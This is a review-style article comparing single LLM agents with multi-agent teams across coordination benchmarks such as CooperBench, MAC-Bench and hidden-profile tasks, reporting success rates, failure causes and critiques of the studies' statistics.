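|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Cuts two logs** | Explores | Explores |
| 2 | **Gives both logs to the woodworker** | Waits | Waits |
| 3 | Cuts another log | **Carves eight sticks** | Waits |
| 4 | Cuts another log | **Gives five sticks to the wizard** | Greets the team |
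| 5 | Waits | Waits | **Makes the staff** |

The judge starts with the step that made the staff. That step needed sticks, which the woodworker carved in round 3 and handed over in round 4. The sticks came from logs that the lumberjack cut in round 1 and handed over in round 2. Five of the 15 actions therefore contributed, for a score of 0.33. In a real run of this task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a score of 0.44.

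The hypothetical team made its staff without error, yet two-thirds of its actions count as wasted. Agents must call a tool in every round, so waiting counts as an action. When each job depends on the one before, some waiting is unavoidable, so a low score partly reflects the task.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best average, 0.320. That average counts each of the 48 failed tasks as zero, so it doesn't show, as Shu and colleagues conclude, that less than a third of all actions contributed to success. On the tasks it solved, Gemini averaged 0.609, so about three in five actions helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved fewer tasks but wasted a smaller share of its actions on those it solved, averaging 0.653.

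Even these figures are probably a little high, because the judge had instructions to count any action that helped somewhat. The judgments are fairly reliable. A person agreed with the judge on 69 of 84 actions (Cohen's kappa 0.64), and three judge models ranked the four agent models in the same order.

### The failures that overall success hides

CCE measures how much effort was useful, but it doesn't identify which part of the planning went wrong. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 897 household tasks designed to do so. Two to four simulated robots find, carry, slice and store things, and each task targets one of four kinds of coordination. The last three columns of the table give the share of tasks each model completed.

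| Kind of coordination | Example | What lowers the coordination score | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task allocation | Put food away and switch off a light | Taking longer than the best parallel schedule | 57.3% | 89.4% | 71.6% |
| Sequential ordering | Fill a cabinet, then close it | Closing it too early | 90.2% | 47.1% | 3.6% |
| Mutual exclusion | Slice several foods with one knife | Reaching for a knife in use, or a slow schedule | 96.5% | 75.7% | 93.5% |
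| Hand-off coordination | Pass objects along by way of a table | Overfilling the table, or waiting at an empty one | 94.2% | 40.6% | 61.6% |
| All tasks | | | 84.8% | 63.1% | 57.6% |

Kimi K2.6 completed more than half of the tasks overall but almost none of those that depend on order. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest total score, but on task allocation it scored 57.3%, compared with 95.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model that completed only 24.6% of all tasks. A developer who chose a model by its total score could easily pick the wrong one for a particular job.

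Success can also hide mistakes within a run. The coordination score for ordering is

C = p × (1 − v/n),

where n is the number of steps whose order matters and v is the number of ordering errors. The factor p is 1 if the run breaks none of the rules and 0.5 if it does. Suppose a robot closes the cabinet while a teammate is still bringing a tomato, and the team has to reopen it. With one error in five steps, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, although the tomato ends up in the closed cabinet and the task counts as a success.

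Some models often reach the goal while breaking a rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1% of all tasks but followed the rules throughout in only 47.2% of its runs, so at least 15.9% of its runs reached the goal despite breaking a rule. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 followed the rules in 96.3% of its runs but completed only 78.5% of the tasks.

All of these scores come from a single planner that sees through every robot's camera and chooses every move, so it is in effect one agent controlling several robots. Chen, Xie and colleagues also ran a smaller trial, with 240 tasks and four models, in which each robot had its own agent. The single planner completed 48.0% of the tasks, separate agents that could broadcast messages completed 39.6%, and separate agents without messages completed 36.7%. The 8.4-point difference between the first two is close to a true coordination gap, since the models and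 tasks were the same. Messages recovered only about a quarter of what the agents lost by planning separately.

Removing the camera images and leaving only text made almost no difference in this trial, so the failures came from poor decisions about who should do what and when, rather than from misreading the images.

### Why private facts go unused

In AgentWorld, an agent without an axe can tell that it needs help. Divided information is harder to deal with, because an agent may not realise that it is missing a fact. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study this problem in groups of people. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are spread among the members.

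Anthropic's post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) applies the method to language models. In decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property, groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. Across 400 runs per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

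Groups of most models did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time, and usually settled confidently on the wrong answer. A stronger model can do much better, as the result for Mythos 5 shows. But its groups still fell well short of a single agent with the same facts, so the gap must come from how the agents shared and used those facts before voting.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) explains where groups lose information. It tests 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups answered 30.1% correctly, while single agents given all the facts answered 80.7% correctly.

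In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent holds one further fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
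- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two together rule out the tunnel. The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by road. But no single fact looks decisive, so an agent that knows only that a truck was heading for the tunnel has little reason to mention it.

Facts that every agent knows are also more likely to come up in discussion than facts only one agent knows. If each of four agents mentions any fact it knows with a probability of 0.3, a fact they all know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a private fact comes up 30% of the time. If each agent holds one private fact, all four come out in fewer than one discussion in a hundred. With eight agents, a shared fact comes up 94% of the time and a private one still only 30%. This simple model fits Li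 and colleagues' finding that larger groups did worse.

The agents don't know that their information differs, so they rarely ask what the others know. They hear their own facts repeated, take this as agreement, and settle on the option those facts favour. Once the group agrees, an agent with contrary evidence may not press it. The agents can generally combine the facts once someone has stated them, so reasoning is a smaller part of the problem.

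People fail in a similar way. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) summarises earlier research in which group members tended to volunteer facts that supported their own first preference. Li and colleagues compared people with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks. The model was worse than people at sharing the facts but better at using them. After discussion, people chose correctly 38.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 agents 23.3%. When they had all the facts from the start, people chose correctly 60.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 73.3%.

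### From game worlds to office work

Shu and colleagues defend their choice of a game as a way to improve measurement, though making a magic staff may not predict anything about office work. In Minecraft, agents spend much of their effort on moving around and placing blocks, so a low score may reflect clumsy control. Simpler games avoid this problem but offer too little variety for long tasks. AgentWorld combines a large world with tools that carry out a whole fight or harvest in one call, so the agents are left to decide what to do and whom to work with.

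This is a good reason to think the scores measure planning, but it isn't evidence that they predict performance on other work. AgentWorld also gives each agent a document with the recipes and locations relevant to the task, which is more complete than the instructions most office workers receive. Without the document, success on the 35-task subset fell from 54.3% to 29.4%.

Most tasks in existing tests of practical work need little coordination, so these tests are not a ready substitute for tests of joint planning. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three popular benchmarks. In GAIA, which tests general assistants, and SWE-bench Verified, 98% of the sampled tasks were a single job or a mostly fixed sequence, as were 74% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

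One study built 48 business and software tasks in which several strands of work depend on each other, and tested four team designs and a single agent on them. The models were GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash, with extended reasoning turned off. No system completed more than three tasks, or 6.25%. Poor coordination can't fully explain the low scores, because the single agent completed three tasks with DeepSeek-Flash and the best team completed two.

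The teams made the same kinds of mistakes in these tasks as in the games. In one task, different agents handled the bookings and the calendar for 20 volunteers, and the dates disagreed for six of them even after a round of corrections. In another, a team's allocations and inspections for a market each made sense separately, but 39 of the 48 inspections didn't match the allocations they depended on. The games therefore seem to reveal a real problem, even if their scores can't predict how often such errors will happen in an office.

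Failures that would be obvious in a game may also go unnoticed in office work. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided medical and disaster-response information among agents and added false evidence to both one agent's private facts and the shared record. Across GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, teams answered the immediate question correctly 64.7% of the time but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time. Their reconstructions of the shared record scored 43.1% for keeping the true facts and removing the false ones.

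Many questions didn't depend on the false facts. When Wan and colleagues used records that still contained errors to write broader clinical plans, 43% of the plans conflicted with those based on the correct record. A missing fact in a hidden-profile task leads directly to a wrong vote, but an error in a patient's record can go undetected through any number of correct answers until a later decision depends on it.

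## Experiments comparing one agent with a managed team

A task requires a team when several agents each hold part of what it needs, but most work doesn't require one. A developer who wants to fix a bug or research a company can give the whole job to one agent, or can set up a managed team by choosing the agents' roles, who may message whom, and how their work is combined. Several experiments give the same work to a single agent and to a managed team.

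The largest of these experiments is Kim and colleagues' study of the five arrangements described earlier. Its figures differ between versions, and those below come from the April 2026 revision. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a journal version, Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

### Six benchmarks and five arrangements

Kim and colleagues ran nine models in all five arrangements on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations, each being one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. They ran eight models on two more benchmarks, because Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, and this added 80 configurations. The models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement used the same tools and task prompts, and each team had three workers. The table gives the average share of tasks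 solved.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator with workers | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answering financial analysts' questions | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 63.1% (orchestrator) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% (peer team) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with email, calendars and customer records | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% (peer team) |
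| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

On average across all benchmarks, the teams performed 0.3% worse than one agent. In finance, however, every kind of team did at least 57% better than one agent, and in PlanCraft every kind did at least 39% worse. Differences on the other four benchmarks were mostly small. Two of those, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, used only 20 tasks per configuration, so a gap of a few points there could easily be due to chance.

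Kim and colleagues also tried to hold compute constant, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for all arrangements. Other figures in the paper are inconsistent with this. One agent and the orchestrated team solved almost the same share of tasks overall (46.6% and 46.3%), but the paper reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the team, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also suggest that the team used more compute, since a single agent could take ten steps, while three workers could take three each in up to five rounds, or 45 in all.

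The teams' losses are therefore more convincing than their gains. Extra compute may explain why a team did better than a single agent, but a team that does worse despite using more compute has a real problem.

### Why parallel work gains and sequential work loses

A single agent crafts a diorite wall in PlanCraft in three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In the orchestrated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, and a third did the crafting. The third agent could have done all of this itself, since the lookup takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. The team instead used its tokens on messages about the task.

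Each hand-off between agents can also lose information, a risk that a single agent avoids. If each hand-off has a 90% chance of conveying the state of the work correctly, a chain of five does so only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Financial questions are different because they can be divided into parts that agents can research independently. When asked about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company filings, and then followed one lead after another without covering any in depth. In the team, one worker read news and regulatory decisions, another read filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None of them had to wait for the others. The orchestrator needed only their conclusions, so they had to communicate only once, at the end. A mistake by one worker didn't stop the others' work.

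Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between Finance Agent and PlanCraft to whether the work divides into parts that can proceed separately, not to difficulty alone. They gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and the two scored nearly the same (0.407 and 0.419). Their conclusion is plausible, but the complexity score is weak evidence for it because one of the score's three components is how badly teams did on the benchmark.

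### How errors spread

When agents work independently, a worker's mistake goes straight into the final answer, with no orchestrator or peer who might catch it. Kim and colleagues estimated from the traces how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent. This trace-level error amplification was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator.

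The paper's second measure, a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. Trace-level amplification also did not predict success by itself once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

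The kinds of error are more useful to a designer than the multipliers. In 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, agents working alone left out a fact they had already established. Teams with an orchestrator did this in 8.3% of cases, and teams of independent agents in 24.1%. Contradictions were also rarer with an orchestrator. In 12.4% of cases, agents in hybrid teams, which have the most channels for messages, misread messages, clashed over who should do what or worked from different versions of the state. Teams with only an orchestrator had these problems in 1.8% of cases.

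### When one agent is already good

If one agent solves nearly everything, a team has little left to gain and still has to pay for coordination. Kim and colleagues put the point at which extra agents stop helping at a solo baseline of about 45%. The number comes from their predictive equation, in which the number of agents enters mainly through

(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × N,

where P is the solo baseline and N is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both expressed in standard deviations from their averages. The bracket reaches zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to solving about 45% of tasks. Above that point, adding agents lowers the predicted score.

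On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this threshold correctly separated 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. It is still a loose guide. The coefficient 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and using those endpoints in the same formula puts the threshold anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above. A peer team still did slightly better than one agent on WorkBench, where one agent solved 62.9% of tasks, and the orchestrator lowered performance on Terminal-Bench even though one agent solved only 34.4%.

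The evidence for this saturation is weaker than Kim and colleagues imply by calling it their most robust result. Because the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, they reran the analysis in a way that treats results from the same benchmark as related. The claim about saturation depends on the term that multiplies the solo baseline by the number of agents, and that term's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The solo baseline by itself remained significant (p = 0.004), but this shows only that tasks which suit one agent tend to suit teams too.

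### Predicting the best arrangement

The full equation has 20 coefficients. Its inputs are a general index of the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the solo baseline and five measures of coordination: overhead, messages per turn, overlap between the agents' work, success relative to resources used, and error amplification. Nine other terms multiply pairs of inputs. One of them suggests that resource-intensive coordination hurts more when a task involves many tools, although this effect was also no longer significant in the stricter analysis.

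The equation explained 37.3% of the variation in success (R²) on configurations left out of the fitting. An equation with only capability, tools and number of agents explained 36.0%, so the solo baseline, the measures of coordination and all the interactions together added only 1.3 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the capability index with each model's average solo score on the six benchmarks, the full equation explained 41.3%.

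The equation was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random guess and 54% for a version that used only the model's capability. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks. The equation predicted success poorly when the researchers left out a whole benchmark, so developers can't count on it for a new kind of task.

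The equation also predicted poorly for new models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that a hybrid team would be best and would solve 56%. Hybrids solved between 39% and 44%, and with all three models either a peer team or a team with an orchestrator did better, at 48% to 50%. The best team beat one agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 points with each Gemini model, so these newer models still benefited from teams on this benchmark.

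### MAC-Bench: four team systems on interdependent work

Kim and colleagues used tasks written for single agents, and many of them gave a team little to coordinate. Chen and colleagues built MAC-Bench, the source of the 48 business and software tasks mentioned in the previous section, to fill this gap. They broke existing tasks into graphs of subtasks, extracted recurring patterns of dependence, combined them into new graphs and wrote a concrete job for each. A typical job has five substantial strands of work. In the housing task, 48 households each need an eligible flat, a settled account, an appointment to collect keys and a handover pack. Moving one household to another flat can change its fee, its collection point and the staff member who meets it.

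The benchmark lets the system choose how to divide the work. The November 2026 experiment compared a single ReAct agent with four existing team systems on GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash. The progress score is the average share of a task's goals that a system achieved. To solve a task, the system had to achieve every goal and leave protected records and existing features intact. The last two columns give median costs per task with DeepSeek-Flash.

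| System | Organisation | Progress, GPT-6 Luna | Progress, DeepSeek-Flash | Solved, of 48 (Luna; DeepSeek) | Tokens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent in one loop | 17.7% | 21.9% | 2; 3 | 13.4 million | 222 |
| Meta-Team | A chairman with three workers, or a planner, developer and reviewer | 22.6% | 23.9% | 3; 2 | 14.5 million | 298 |
| Superagent | A router that sends tickets to workers, who can start subagents | 9.7% | 7.7% | 1; 0 | 15.0 million | 132 |
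| Magentic-One | An orchestrator that keeps a record of progress and chooses who acts next | 6.5% | 7.6% | 0; 0 | 15.0 million | 306 |
| AOrchestra | An orchestrator that delegates to fresh workers, one at a time | 5.4% | 6.0% | 0; 0 | 15.0 million | 995 |

With both models, three of the four teams did much worse than a single agent. Meta-Team did slightly better than the single agent, but its 2.0-point lead with DeepSeek-Flash had a 95% interval from −6.1 to 10.1, which includes zero. It beat the single agent on 15 tasks, tied on 20 and lost on 13. Meta-Team also had the advantage of adapting its teams on separate development tasks before the test. The result doesn't establish that its way of organising agents is better than using a single agent.

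On MAC-Bench's eight finance tasks with DeepSeek-Flash, the single agent made 30.7% progress and Meta-Team made 8.3%, although Meta-Team did better on service and project management. A task's subject is a poor guide to whether the work divides well. Kim and colleagues' financial questions required research that workers could do separately, whereas a MAC-Bench finance task has seven to ten strands, and its credits, expenses and balances have to agree with one another.

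Chen and colleagues report token and call counts but not monetary costs. Each task had a cap of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, the same for every system, and between 34 and 44 of each system's 48 DeepSeek-Flash runs stopped at the cap. The scores therefore measure how much a system can finish within a fixed token limit. AOrchestra made more than four times as many calls as the single agent and finished far less. Superagent made the fewest calls but used about 15 million tokens, so its call count alone would understate its token use.

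### Dependencies and shared resources

To find where the teams failed, Chen and colleagues examined nine business tasks in the DeepSeek-Flash runs. They chose 14 dependencies, such as a calendar entry that must match a booking, and checked whether the two sides agreed. For Meta-Team, they agreed in 35.6% of cases and conflicted in 8.9%, and at least one side was missing in 55.6%. Unfinished work was a much bigger problem than inconsistent work, as one would expect when most runs hit the token cap. In the housing task, AOrchestra assigned flats to all 48 households but never wrote a handover record.

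Finished work was often inconsistent too. In six dependencies, different agents completed the two sides for every item, and five of the six contained conflicts. For a radio programme, one AOrchestra worker recorded a segment's permitted speaker label in the rights register as "Contributor 01". Almost half an hour later, the orchestrator asked another worker for transcripts with the "exact allowed label", and that worker wrote "Presenter". The register and the transcripts conflicted for all 24 segments. Both workers saved their files successfully, so the tools' responses gave no sign of a problem.

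The mismatched dates in a Meta-Team run of the volunteer task, described earlier, show why checking each agent's work separately isn't enough. All six affected volunteers could attend in either week, so each date was acceptable by itself. Only comparing the bookings with the calendar would have revealed the error.

Shared resources create similar conflicts. In one task, two students can each use either of two interpreting services, but each service has only one free place, so the plan fails if both students get the same one. Chen and colleagues made six such checks on four tasks, too few to rank the systems on how well they share resources.

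In software tasks, agents often share the code itself. While repairing a Python build tool, Meta-Team's planner claimed the command-line file, told the developer not to edit it, and gave the developer the file that sets up an isolated environment. This kept the two agents from overwriting each other's work, but it left nobody responsible for the connection between the files. The planner wrote commands that called a part of the environment that a test had already shown was missing. The planner's own small tests passed, but 29 of 43 broader tests then failed. The planner next repaired an unrelated setting, and the run ended with three of five goals complete.

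### Team size and token cost

All these teams had a fixed design. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 while keeping the roles, prompts and model the same. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book about software projects, which argues that adding people can make a late project later. The tasks were eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and the model was Moonshot AI's kimi-k2-turbo-preview.

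Wu and colleagues measure tokens per agent, T(n)/n, where T(n) is the total that n agents use. This figure fell as the team grew, reached its lowest point at about eight agents for most applications, and then rose. They call this lowest point the empirical optimum, but total consumption rose throughout, so a single agent was always the cheapest option for a customer who pays for the whole project. For example, if one agent uses 10,000 tokens and eight agents use 40,000, tokens per agent halve to 5,000, but the project uses four times as many tokens.

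A simple model shows how such a minimum can arise. Let the total be

T(n) = a + bn + cn²,

where a is a fixed cost of the project, b is each agent's own work, and c reflects communication between pairs of agents. Tokens per agent are then a/n + b + cn. The first term shrinks as more agents share the fixed cost, the last grows with communication, and the sum is lowest at n = √(a/c). A minimum at eight means only that the fixed cost is 64 times c. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the website works.

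Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure captures neither quality nor speed, and they didn't compare the quality of the applications across team sizes, so the finding is no reason to prefer teams of eight. Kim and colleagues measured success with up to nine agents and found that the best size depended on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while a peer team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best with fewer.

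Wu and colleagues measured quality in a separate experiment on five web applications, using the small and dated model moonshot-v1-8k. A coordinator with specialists completed 85.7% of the required functions, and the coding agent Claude Code completed 82.0%. The two used almost the same number of tokens, but the team took longer. The coordinator's team had a much larger lead over MetaGPT, an older team system (84% to 51%), but used four times as many tokens.

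### Would one agent with equal compute do as well?

A sceptic could argue that all the gains reported so far are real but come from teams using more compute rather than from teamwork, and that a single agent with the same compute would match most of the teams.

Good evidence supports the claim. Tran and Kiela found that it held for multi-step questions at nearly every budget they tried, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that many published advantages of teams disappear when the baseline can take several samples. On MAC-Bench, which tests long practical tasks, three of four teams did worse than one agent under the same token cap, and the fourth did not differ significantly from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two agents also did worse than one on CooperBench, which tests coding agents that work as equals.

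The financial questions in Kim and colleagues' study provide the strongest evidence for teams. The orchestrated team led a single agent by 28 points, though its extra tokens may explain some of that lead. The paper's efficiency figures imply that independent agents, which never exchanged messages, used only about a quarter more tokens than one agent, averaged over benchmarks. They still led by about 20 points in finance. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from exploring more in parallel, and perhaps 8 points from adding an orchestrator, which more than doubled token use compared with the independent agents. Nobody has shown what a single agent would score with 45 steps instead of ten, or what several separate runs would score if one final call combined their results.

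The claim should fail when a single agent can't make good use of its token allowance. This can happen when the relevant facts are hard to find in a long context, a case that Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't rule out. It can also happen when steps are limited, because an agent that must stop after ten steps can't use its remaining tokens.

Teams can also gain by combining different models. *AgentBalance* (2025) describes a method that chooses a team's models first and then how they communicate. At matched token budgets, its teams often beat single-model baselines. On the tightest budget, they scored 71.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while a rival method for designing teams scored 61.8%. MMLU's questions are static, and much of the benefit may come from choosing a suitable model, which a developer could also do for a single agent. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models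 under an orchestrator, the teams averaged 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model.

A fair comparison between a team and a single agent requires equal access to information as well as equal compute. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out that teams often make more searches or retrieve more documents than the single agent they are compared with, so a better score may reflect better information. They gave five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and prompts, with web search turned off, and had them forecast 100 prediction markets. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two arrangements differed significantly. The sample was small, so this doesn't show that they perform equally well.

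Token counts can mislead when single agents and teams do different tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes an industrial maintenance competition in which single-agent runs used almost twice as many tokens as team runs. The difference reflects the mix of tasks, because the single agents received most of the work-order decisions, which use many tokens. The team tasks used fewer tokens but took the longest to finish.

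## Experiments with agents that work as equals on overlapping tasks

A team of peers has no orchestrator to notice when two agents' results don't fit together, so the agents have to settle among themselves who changes what. This is hardest when their tasks overlap, for example when two programmers' agents edit the same function or several people's assistants fill one shared food order. Two benchmarks from 2026 test such cases. CooperBench pairs agents that share a codebase, and MAMUBench gives each of several users their own agent.

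### CooperBench: two features in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 popular open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task consists of two small features to be added to the same version of a library. Each feature goes to a different agent, which sees only its own feature's description. The researchers wrote 199 features in 34 pools and made a task from every pair of features within a pool, so a pool of six yields 15 tasks.

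Each pool also has a single solution that implements all its features and passes all their tests, so the two features in a task are always compatible. They affect the same parts of the code, however, and their individual reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks.

Each agent works on its own copy of the code and can't see its partner's. Either agent can send a message at any time, which the other sees at its next step. When both have finished or used up their 100 actions, the harness merges their work with Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Git combines two sets of changes automatically unless they conflict by touching the same block of lines. If the automatic merge fails, the harness tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

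For the solo baseline, one agent implements both features. These results are for models from 2025.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Coordination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 points |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 points |

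The two strongest models solved only a little over half as many tasks in pairs as alone. Khatua and colleagues put the pairs' score at about 25%, slightly below what their own counts imply. Their abstract gives the average loss as 30%, but in the counts for all five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks. A shortage of resources doesn't explain the loss, since two agents could take 200 actions between them and a single agent 100.

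The small gaps for the Qwen models don't show that they cooperate well, because the success rate of a model that solves 6% of tasks alone can fall by at most 6 percentage points. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On the hardest tasks, agents usually failed whether they worked alone or together.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks that were clearly easier than average, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Larger teams may have had more features to get right, which would lower their scores even with perfect coordination. If each agent brought one feature and the features succeeded independently, the score for pairs would imply an 83% chance of success per feature, and the expected scores would be 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual scores are well below that, so coordination probably got worse. But none of the three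 percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 46, so the team sizes may not have been tested on the same set.

### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages made merge conflicts significantly rarer for four of the five models, but they did not make success more likely. Averaged over the models, pairs solved 17.1% of tasks with messages and 17.6% without.

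Part of the explanation is that the agents used their messages to avoid conflicts that software could mostly fix afterwards. With GPT-5, the plain merge produced working code in 20.4% of tasks when agents could talk and 13.9% when they couldn't, but both figures were 27.9% after the harness tried its repairs.

The content of the messages also mattered. Agents agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to groupby, a function in the Python library Jinja, which fills in templates. Groupby sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. One option would treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups, and the other would reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same short list of settings at the top of the function.

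The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and who would edit which lines. The first agent correctly left its option off by default. The second agent added both options to its own copy to prevent a conflict, but reported that the first agent's option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed, although one sentence stating the correct default would have been enough to prevent this.

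Khatua and colleagues call the first kind of agreement spatial coordination and the second semantic coordination. *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, a benchmark from September 2026, looks for the same problem by running hidden tests on patches that merge cleanly. (*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) attributes the failures it measures to agents working from stale information.)

The agents may focus so much on line numbers partly because of their instructions. The CooperBench prompt includes instructions to prevent merge conflicts and share exact line ranges, but none to agree on defaults, names or data types. Khatua and colleagues found that rewording the prompt brought only marginal improvements, but their revisions mostly targeted conflicts and missing status updates. Instructions to agree on behaviour might work better.

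Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. The pattern held in seven of eight difficulty bands, but it doesn't show that early planning prevents conflicts or makes runs more likely to succeed. Agents may find it easier to write an early plan when a task is easy to divide. A later CooperBench analysis of GPT-5.5 teams with a lead agent found the opposite pattern, with conflicts in 81% of teams that declared early who owned what and 71% of the rest. Perhaps agents discuss ownership most when they can already see that their work overlaps.

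### The causes of 50 failed runs

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by pairs of agents and assigned each a cause. In 42% of them, an agent had wrong expectations about its partner's work, even though the partner had described it. In one run, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where that code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as though the partner's code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed.

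Broken commitments accounted for another 32%. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing from the merged code, and the partner, which had relied on the report, had no way to verify it.

The remaining 26% resulted from poor communication. For instance, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer, so both continued with assumptions that might not match.

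The ranking of the causes is uncertain because it is based on only 50 runs, and the categories are much coarser than those of MAST, the scheme Cemri and colleagues developed from traces of agent teams. The three shares also add up to 100%, so no failures are attributed to plain coding errors. Yet even the best model failed more than half the tasks when working alone, so many of the pairs' failures probably had nothing to do with coordination.

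Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that social intelligence, not coding skill, is the key bottleneck. One exchange seems to support this. An agent warned its partner that they would have a conflict if the partner added both a section header and the first agent's code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both, and the merged code kept the partner's faulty version. But the agents also couldn't see the code they were arguing about, which could explain many of these failures.

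### When agents can see each other's code

Programmers on a real team can open a colleague's branch, read it and run its tests. CooperBench's agents could do none of this, so its coordination gap might mostly measure the effect of isolating the agents from each other's work. The project's later experiments suggest that this is largely true.

In May 2026, the project ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex with several ways of sharing work. CooperBench (2026) gives the results for the full benchmark, and the ablation study cited above compares these ways of sharing work on the same 50 pairs.

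| Arrangement | 50 pairs | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two peers, messages only | 26% | not run |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two peers with a shared Git repository | 56% | 51% |
| A lead and a member, with a task list and shared files | 62% | 61% |

With messages alone, two agents still solved only about half as many tasks as one agent, so a newer model didn't close the gap. A shared repository closed most of it. It is less clear whether peers with a repository do as well as one agent. They did better on the 50 task pairs but worse on the full benchmark, and in a repeat on the same 50 pairs one agent came out ahead, 27 to 25. In another harness, mini-SWE-agent, one agent solved 56% and peers with a repository solved 42%. CooperBench (2026) estimates the noise in such 50-pair results at about seven points either way.

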